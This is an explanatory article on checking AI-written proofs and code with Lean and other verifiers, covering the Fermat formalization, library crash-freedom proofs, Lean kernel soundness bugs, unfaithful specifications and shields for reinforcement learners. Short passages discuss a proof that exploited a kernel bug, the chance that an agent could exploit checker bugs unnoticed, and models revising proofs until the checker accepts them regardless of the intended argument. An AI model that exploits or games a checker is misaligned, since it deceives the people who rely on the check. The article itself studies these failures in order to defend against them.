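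Attempts to prove properties also uncovered bugs, because a false property can't be proved. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a security flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs caused data to overflow the memory set aside for it. When Claude had to fix a library first, the proof covers only the repaired version, not the old one that people may still be using.

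The guarantee also assumes that the program runs as a single thread, contains all its code in one file and has a fixed amount of memory, and that the formal models of RISC-V and Linux are correct. OpenNET notes that errors involving several threads, separately loaded libraries or faulty hardware could still occur. The guarantee covers only the code that the chosen entry points reach, which may leave out some of a library's functions. Claude failed on some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

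The comparison with seL4 makes the progress look greater than it was, because the property for the 123 libraries is much weaker. The seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires, whereas an image decoder that always returned a blank picture would satisfy the libraries' property. In the same project, however, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard.

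*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a chip family that is much more common in laptops and servers than RISC-V and harder to model. Leip explains that because the proof is about compiled code, people don't have to trust the compiler. But the proof applies only to one exact file, so a developer who recompiles the program may need a new proof.

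In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) used AI agents to prove something more demanding, that the unmodified machine code of the Signal messaging protocol has several security properties. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and chip descriptions. The kernel can't check whether those 26,000 lines are correct, so people have to make sure they are. That is a lot to read, but it is about 1/250 as much as the agents wrote.

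### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. According to Anthropic, mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them found a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to repair. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty version, but only if someone had first written out every step in a formal language. Mathematicians expected that to take years even for the corrected proof, and Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been leading an effort to do it since 2024.

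Claude did it in 11 days in 2026. Dozens of copies worked together to produce 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. People guided the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents what to prove next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others. An agent could then pick one theorem from the map and prove it without understanding the rest.

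According to *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena Project blog, Fermat's Last Theorem was the last open item on a list of 100 theorems that people had been formalizing for 20 years. Claude followed a simplified account of Wiles's argument from 1995, while Buzzard had been formalizing a more modern proof. Claude also had to develop several areas of mathematics in Lean, which would be impossible in a system with a fixed vocabulary.

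For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the first formal proof of the four-colour theorem at about 60,000 lines.

| Subject of the proof | Year | Lines of proof | Written by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-colour theorem | 2005 | 60,000 | People |
| seL4 operating system kernel | 2009 | 200,000 | People |
| Signal's machine code | 2026 | 6.5 million | AI agents |
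| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | 13 million | AI agents |
| Crash-freedom of 123 libraries | 2026 | 180 million | AI agents |

Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, since AI agents may write longer proofs than people would. About 7% of the substantive lines in the Fermat proof came from the failed early attempts.

Even checking a proof of this size takes a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof, but his own machine quickly ran out of memory. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he writes that he told the company he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled there. Checking the proof still takes far less computation than finding it, for which Claude generated about six billion tokens, but few mathematicians own such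 a machine.

### Certificates for controllers

Engineers use the same division of labour for controllers, the programs that steer machines. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how a single function can prove that a system settles at a target state. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of the system, like height in a valley. The number is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Because it always falls as the system moves, the system must end up at the target.

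Take a 1 kg cart on a rail, where x is its distance from the target and y its velocity. The controller pushes with a force of −x − y, so x changes at the rate y, and y changes at the rate −x − y. A natural first guess for a Lyapunov function is V = x² + y². Its rate of change is

2x · y + 2y · (−x − y) = −2y²

This is zero whenever the cart is momentarily still, for example at x = 1 and y = 0. V should be falling there, so a checker rejects the guess. A better candidate is V = 3x² + 2xy + 2y², whose rate of change is

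(6x + 2y) · y + (2x + 4y) · (−x − y) = −2x² − 2y²

This is negative everywhere except at the target, and V is positive everywhere except at the target because it equals 2x² + y² + (x + y)². The cart therefore comes to rest at the target from any starting point. Finding the numbers 3, 2 and 2 takes some work, but checking them takes only a few lines of algebra.

The certificate also bounds how far the cart can get from the target. If the cart starts at rest 1 metre away, V starts at 3 and can only fall. V is at least 2.5x², which exceeds 3 at any distance beyond 1.1 metres, so the cart never gets that far away.

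No general method exists for finding Lyapunov functions for complicated systems, so researchers train neural networks to represent them. A typical procedure alternates between two programs. One adjusts the network so that the Lyapunov conditions hold on a sample of states, and the other searches for a state where they fail. The procedure adds any such state to the sample and stops when the second program proves that none remain.

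Checking a learned certificate takes more computation than checking the algebra above. If the controller or the Lyapunov function is a neural network, the second program has to be a network verifier, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of units. The proof also usually covers only a limited range of states. Verification is practical for a system with a few state variables, such as a pendulum or a simple drone, but much harder for one with dozens.

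A certificate also depends on the equations, so a valid one covers a real cart only as far as they describe it. If the cart weighs 2 kg, the same push changes its velocity half as fast, and the rate of change of V becomes −x² + 3xy. At x = 1 and y = 1 this is 2, so V is rising and the certificate is invalid. This doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. It still brings the heavier cart to rest, but proving that takes a different function.

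### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

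According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026), Lean's kernel builds a second, auxiliary type for some definitions of new types. If a definition had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the parameter was left out of the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. By using a meaningless expression for that parameter, someone could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a short demonstration of the bug.

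Lean users can protect themselves by running a second checker written by different people. The main one, nanoda, should have caught the error, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug and also accepted the disproof. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the disproof triggered both bugs, although he can't rule out that the AI had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He also thinks that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. In a design from the 1970s, the kernel contains only the basic rules of inference and doesn't need to store whole proofs for rechecking.

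Two days later, de Moura described the kind of case that Paulson had missed. A researcher at OpenAI had used a security-focused AI system to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is therefore worth running, although the Collatz episode shows that two checkers can fail on the same proof.

Lean's developers have since verified a checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. It comes with a proof that the statements it accepts can't contradict each other. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so some circularity remains. Bugs in the compiler could still cause errors, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming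 language, and proved that the translation follows the same method. An error would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed.

Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds. But de Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest developments, such as the Fermat proof. Another project has more than 50 million lines. A second check is therefore hardest for the largest proofs, which are also the ones people are least able to read.

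In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. More depended on the checker there than in the Fermat project, because mathematicians already knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. That is reassuring about current agents, but a successful exploit might go unnoticed.

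Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a very short bogus proof with blue check marks beside it, suggesting that Lean accepted it. The cause was an error in a function that extracts pieces of text. Ilunga stresses that the kernel's logic was not at fault, and Lean's developers have fixed the error. Anyone who relies on the check marks is trusting other software as well as the kernel.

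### Extra axioms

A valid proof can also rest on an assumption that nobody should grant. Lean lets authors add axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. An author could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines by declaring it an axiom and then citing it. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, because the conclusion follows from the axiom.

Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians merge equivalent objects into one, and the third lets them pick an element from any non-empty collection. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only these three. Unfinished steps also appear in the list, so marking a gap "to be proved later" doesn't hide it.

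The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even if nobody edits the theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about even numbers that depended on two axioms in one release of Lean and on all three in the next, because the new release proved a background fact in a different way. The change is harmless, but an auditor who compared the list with an old record might suspect tampering.

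Mistakes by the people who set up the problem may be more common than cheating by the model. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the company never caught Claude adding axioms while verifying one of its systems. However, a mistake in the trusted definitions had made one theorem weaker than the company's paper claimed, and Claude proved the stronger version anyway. No proof checker could have caught that mistake, because it checks only whether the proof fits the formal statement, not whether the statement is the one people meant.

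### Outputs that no checker can judge

A checker needs a formal claim and something that establishes it, and most of what people ask of a chatbot has neither. No formal property captures whether a summary of a contract is fair, whether a diagnosis is right, or whether someone should accept a job. People can check a forecast against what happens, but usually only after they have acted on it. Some tasks are partly checkable. If an AI agent books a trip, a program can confirm that the trip is within budget, but not that the traveller will like the hotel.

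Checking one output also gives no assurance about the next. Claude's proofs show that 239 programs don't crash on the inputs they cover. If a hospital then asks Claude which of the libraries to use, the answer has no proof, and the earlier proofs give no reason to believe it.

An accepted proof also reveals nothing about the model's motives. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so people can use proofs from a model they don't trust. For the same reason, a model with harmful goals could write thousands of valid proofs and have the same record as a well-meaning one.

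Checked output can still do harm in ways the proof doesn't cover. Buzzard ran the Fermat code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files when he compiled it. Similarly, a library that never crashes could still send users' passwords to a stranger, unless the specification rules that out.

Developers could restrict a model to outputs that a checker can judge. This would suit a system that writes proofs or safety-critical code, but it would exclude most of what people use chatbots for.

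## Whether the formal specification says what was meant

A proof checker can establish that a formal statement is true, but people have to make sure that it is the statement they meant. A model that writes Lean isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary of predicates, but someone has to check that each definition it adds means what was intended.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard's Xena Project post on checked proofs gives an example like this:

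```
def FLT : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem can be false in Lean. An example is "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ." If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. The correct version also requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

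Lean compiles the false statement because it is well-typed. Someone would notice the mistake only after trying and failing to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice. If the author had excluded zero but typed n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement would cover only cubes, a case mathematicians proved centuries before Wiles, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

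*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates both kinds of mistake with the calculus theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the interval from 0 to 1, including its endpoints) attains its maximum. Lean compiles a faithful version of the theorem and two unfaithful ones. In the faithful version, a compact set that is not empty contains a point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point y. The second version omits "not empty" and is false, because an empty set contains no x. The third swaps the order to "for every y there is an x where the function is at least as large", which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

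### Definitions that few people have read

Some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. According to Buzzard, stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of Lean on top of the standard library.

The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those lines carefully, and he considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no definition describes the wrong group, because that error would probably leave a gap in the list, and nobody could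 then prove the list complete. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that Lean has checked the paper's main claim.

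### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a Lean proof may offer no support for the written proof it accompanies. One of their examples is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 a faulty proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This can't be right, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and p(x) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. GPT-6 returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and the original argument was still wrong.

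They found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Another estimate differs in both its form and its proof.

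Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument runs as follows:

1. A textbook picks a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, x_k) with whole-number coefficients. It defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x_k.
2. It sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
3. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n it doesn't, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0.
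4. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark if N does not exist, so it has to find out. When k is at least 9, no algorithm can do this for every polynomial, even with the help of an oracle that can tell whether any given program will halt.
5. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N produces an endless series of harder problems. A translator that always answers correctly would have to solve them all.

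Lean doesn't prevent a bad translation in this example. Its usual function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the equation.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes reports that it can't tell. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but people routinely prove that particular programs do. A translator could also add "if N exists" to the statement, which changes the author's claim slightly but makes the gap visible.

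Bastounis and colleagues also describe a simpler cause of the Navier-Stokes differences. The AI revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards it for following the written argument.

How much these differences matter depends on what someone wants from the proof. If the theorem is correctly stated and Lean accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true whatever the paper says, as Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge. Mathematicians who want to understand the argument, or to reuse the bound with m + 4 derivatives, still need the paper to be right. Someone who wants to know whether a program can crash needs only the theorem, so their main risk is a mistake in its statement.

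### How often models get statements wrong

Mistakes in formal statements are common. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 university-level statements into Lean. Of the translations by the paper's own agent, 87.2% compiled, but two language models used as judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked the rejected translations and found that real errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between those figures.

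In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta claimed in its paper that 56% of the target statements in that book had a formal version, but the user could not find a single formal version without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

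*FaithformBench* (2026) studies how models translate false statements into formal ones. A faithful translation of a false claim should also be false, but a model may turn it into a true one, which the paper calls silent correction. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, repeat one of its examples, the claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A model translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51.

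### Four ways to misdescribe a search

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs for them. A proof shows that every input meeting the precondition gives an output meeting the postcondition.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate what can go wrong with a program that searches a sorted list for a number. It should return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the answer for 20 is 1 and the answer for 24 is −1. Here are four faulty specifications and their effects:

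| Mistake | Effect on the proof |
| --- | --- |
| The precondition requires every number to be larger than the one before | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers |
| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list | A correct program that relies on sorting fails |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | No program can pass, because some searches find nothing |
| The postcondition allows any position where the number occurs | A program that returns 3 for the number 20 can pass |

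The second and third mistakes are a nuisance, but they would be noticed when the proof failed. The first and last are more dangerous because they can let a faulty program pass.

Agarwal and colleagues tested models on 581 harder problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51% to 58%, even though they could often write correct code for the problems where their specifications failed.

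*VeriContest* (May 2026) reports a similar gap. The best scores were 97.5% for writing code, 57.2% for specifications, and 13.8% for proofs. Proofs were therefore still harder than specifications for the models tested. Agents have since written much larger proofs, which suggests that this order is changing.

A useless specification can also get a high test score. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 189 problems from the VERINA benchmark with 161 from the CLEVER benchmark. They wrote one specification by hand to probe the scoring. Its postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition accepted none of the required inputs. Any program would satisfy such a specification, because the program doesn't have to work on any input. The example shows that tests of outputs alone would miss this mistake, though not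 how often models make it.

### When the reference is wrong

CLEVER tests a specification by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to a human-written reference. In its original evaluation, no system succeeded on more than 3 of the 161 problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran newer agents on the benchmark and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

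The references for the other 80 or so problems were sound, but a description could still have more than one reasonable meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an apparently valid specification for 78 of 80 problems but matched the reference on only 65. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of the problems it had not yet matched. It produced 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 of them matched a reference. The agents judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

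These results show that some of the failures behind the low scores on such benchmarks come from faulty references or from the ambiguity of ordinary language. Some ambiguities can be resolved only by the person who wrote the statement, so a better model wouldn't remove them.

A mismatch can also arise when a model describes existing software and then proves something about the description, because the description may not match the code. Tolmach and Klaus recount a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that runs on several servers at once. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm etcd uses, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries avoided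 this problem because they were about the compiled programs themselves.

### Checking a chatbot against company rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. Language models translate the company's policy into variables and logical rules, which the company's experts can correct.
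2. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and the answer into the same variables.
3. If enough of the translations agree (by default, all three), a solver works out whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on something the user hasn't said.

In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Admission is $37.50. A 40% senior discount reduces this to $22.50, a $10 processing fee raises it to $32.50, and a 10% tax brings it to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than the senior has.

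But visitors may pay part of the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of credit. Using credits cuts the discount to 25%, so the fee is $38.125 including processing. The senior can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, so the senior can get in. The solver found this option, while two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer.

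The result still depends on how one reads the policy, which applies the tax to "the final expense". Only the park can say what it meant by that. An and colleagues take the phrase to mean what the visitor spends. If it meant the fee of $38.125 instead, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot would be right.

An and colleagues tested the service on 1,689 answers. The table compares it with a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, that judged the answers directly:

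| | AWS's service | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 of 558 | 49 of 558 |
| Correct answers approved | 169 of 1,131 | 622 of 1,131 |
| Share of approvals that were mistaken | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| "Soundness" | 99.4% | 97.1% |

"Soundness" here means something different from the soundness of extracted rules. An and colleagues define it as the share of all decisions that were not mistaken approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. The service approved few answers overall, which partly explains why it approved few wrong ones.

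AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". If accuracy means the share of answers classified correctly, the service scored 42.4% in this test, because it withheld approval from most of the correct answers. AWS may be using another measure. A cautious checker can still be useful where a wrong approval would do serious harm and a person can review the answers it doesn't approve, but its approval is far from a mathematical guarantee.

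The vocabulary also limits what the service can detect. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service might approve the claim.

### From memory errors to harm

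Some properties are much easier to state than others. A memory error, for example, occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. An engineer can define this once, in terms of addresses and instructions, and use the definition for hundreds of programs without knowing what they are for.

Other properties of software require decisions about what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, engineers have to decide, for instance, whether items must come out in the order they went in and whether the computer can run out of memory.

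Rules about people are harder because they use words that require judgement. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports that translating policies into logic improved decisions considerably when the policies were objective, but helped little when they were subjective, because the language models made mistakes when they turned the text into facts. For example, a content policy might forbid messages intended to cause harm. That rule is easy to write in logic, but applying it still requires deciding whether a particular message is intended to cause harm.

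"The system never harms a person" is even harder to specify. Almost any action carries some risk, so the property has to allow for probability and say what counts as harm. It also needs a comparison, since refusing to act can hurt people too. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests that a specification could limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This is precise, but the choice of comparison matters. A system that sent every ambulance an hour late would still do better than one that sent none, so it could meet the specification while people died who would have lived under the dispatcher it replaced.

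### Checking the specification itself

The most direct remedy is to test a specification on examples before proving anything about it. Agarwal and colleagues converted specifications into programs that accept or reject particular inputs and outputs. They tested these with Codeforces' own tests and with "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed errors that the official tests missed. Adding more tests steadily lowered the models' scores, so a small set of tests would have made the specifications look better than they were. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

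A computer can also search for counterexamples. *FaithformBench* describes looking for values that make a statement's assumptions true and its conclusion false, which would expose the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros. A statement with impossible assumptions has no counterexamples, so it needs a separate check that some values satisfy the assumptions. That check would catch the claim about 3ˣ = 5 and the specification that accepted no inputs.

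A third method is independent restatement, which AWS's service does by having several models translate the same text and comparing the results. In An and colleagues' test, requiring three translations to agree cut mistaken approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. This check misses errors when all three models mistranslate the text in the same way.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They apply this to Texas laws on transport and on parks and wildlife. A difference between the formal versions reveals an error, but the check can miss errors because if the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second translation may lack it too.

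*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that guards against this by comparing the English restatement with the original policy. The model that writes the restatement is given only the formal rule, so it can't copy the original wording. The pipeline also numbers each requirement in the policy and checks that some rule covers it. Even so, a rule that relies on a wrong assumption about the available facts may never apply, and the system won't report an error.

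All these methods still need human review, because only people can say what they meant. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that draw reviewers' attention to hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Reviewers can also make mistakes, like those in CLEVER's references, and they need different kinds of knowledge. A Lean expert can see that a theorem about natural numbers has to exclude zero, but only someone who runs the park knows what the tax applies to.

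## The learned step from raw data to symbols

A correct specification protects people only if the system that follows it perceives the world correctly. A rule that makes a car stop for pedestrians won't protect a pedestrian whom the car's software mistakes for a lamp post. Proofs about the rules assume that the labeling function, which turns camera images into facts such as "a pedestrian is ahead", gives correct output.

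### A shield for a water tank

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. To keep the trials safe, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place a small program called a shield between the learner and the world. In their example, the learner controls the inlet valve of a hot water tank and tries to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield works like this:

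1. The tank is in some exact physical state, which includes the water level.
2. An observer function, which is the labeling function here, reduces that state to the facts that the rules mention.
3. A safety automaton reads these facts and the valve settings second by second. It enters an error state as soon as they break a rule. Another automaton describes how the water level can change.
4. An algorithm treats the two automata as a game with 602 states, in which the environment chooses the next water level and the shield chooses the next action. It finds every state from which the shield can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
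5. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds. In that time, 6 litres could flow in and none out, so 94 litres could become 100. A program that checked only the current level would react too late.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and blocks no action unnecessarily. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so the learner can be a neural network of any size. The shield has to stay in place after training, because the learner may still choose unsafe actions.

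The proof assumes that the model of the tank is correct, much as some safety proposals assume a correct world model. If a burst pipe drains 5 litres per second, the tank can run dry, but the game counts this as a win for the shield because the model ruled out such a leak. The proof also assumes that the observer function returns the true water level.

### Reading the level from a camera

Suppose an engineer replaces the tank's gauge with a camera and a neural network that estimates the level. The 100-litre tank contains 97 litres, but the network estimates 90. The shield therefore lets the learner open the valve, which must then stay open for three seconds. In that time the total may rise to 103 litres and overflow the tank, even if the network's later readings are correct.

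The proof is still valid, but it shows only that the sequence of readings and actions obeys the rules as long as the readings change in ways the model allows. The proof doesn't establish that the readings match the tank, and the engineer needs that premise to conclude anything about the water.

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, combined object detection with formal safety constraints for learners whose only input is images. Their system avoided all unsafe behaviour on every benchmark problem and still earned competitive rewards. They also proved that their constraints leave every safe strategy available to the learner. The absence of unsafe behaviour, however, is an experimental result, so it is evidence about images like those in the benchmarks.

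### Adding up the risk

The risk of a whole run has a simple upper bound. Let V be the event that the system breaks a safety rule at some point, and E the event that at least one label is wrong. Every violation happens either in a run with a label error or in a run without one, so

P(V) ≤ P(E) + P(V | no label errors)

If the model of the environment is right, a shield makes the last term zero, so the bound is P(E), the chance of a label error.

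That chance grows quickly with the length of the run. Suppose a detector misses a hazard once in 1,000 steps and the misses are independent. The chance of getting through n steps without a miss is 0.999ⁿ:

| Steps with a hazard in view | Chance of at least one miss |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A system that makes ten decisions per second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To keep the chance of even one miss over that period below 1%, the detector could miss only about one hazard in a million.

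The bound is pessimistic because many errors are harmless. If the tank is half full, it doesn't matter whether the network reads 50 litres or 57. An engineer could count only the errors that would make the shield allow an unsafe action, but would then need many test images of nearly full or nearly empty tanks, which may be rare.

### Errors that come together

Real detectors don't make independent errors. If a network misses a pedestrian in one video frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later, because the image has hardly changed.

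In an extreme case, a detector might work perfectly except in dense fog, where it misses everything. Suppose one drive in 1,000 takes place in such fog and every drive has 10,000 steps with a hazard in view. The overall miss rate is the same as before, but the pattern is very different:

| | Independent misses | Misses only in fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of hazards missed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
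| Drives with at least one miss | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Average misses in such a drive | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance of missing a hazard three frames in a row | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |

When a detector's errors are correlated across frames, most drives are safer, but looking again no longer helps. If the errors are independent, a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame will almost certainly see them in the next, but a car in fog won't see them in any frame.

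The bound on P(V) holds in both cases because it doesn't assume independence, but the amount of testing needed to estimate P(E) differs. Even with three million frames, if they come from only 300 drives, there is a 74% chance that none of those drives was in fog.

### Agents that doubt their labels

An agent can also go wrong by treating its errors as independent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study this with reward machines, which are automata that track an agent's progress through a task. In their example, a robot must dig up gold and then deliver it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. For one patch of pyrite, it puts the probability of gold at 60%. If it rounds this up to "gold", it will head for the depot with worthless rock.

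Keeping the probability is less safe than it seems, because the obvious way to update it treats every look as new evidence. If the robot digs in the same place five times, its belief that it has found gold at least once rises to 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. It should stay at 60%, because the robot has made the same guess about the same rock five times. Li and colleagues warn that such errors can be dangerous. One of their alternatives trains a model to estimate the reward machine's state directly from the agent's whole history, so it can learn that looking at the same rock again adds no new evidence.

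In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) study a harder problem, in which the agent must also learn the reward machine from unreliable labels. One of their examples shows why a sensor's accuracy can mislead. An agent moves around a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the sensor correctly detects coffee 198 times and gives 106 false alarms, so when it reports coffee, it is right only 65% of the time.

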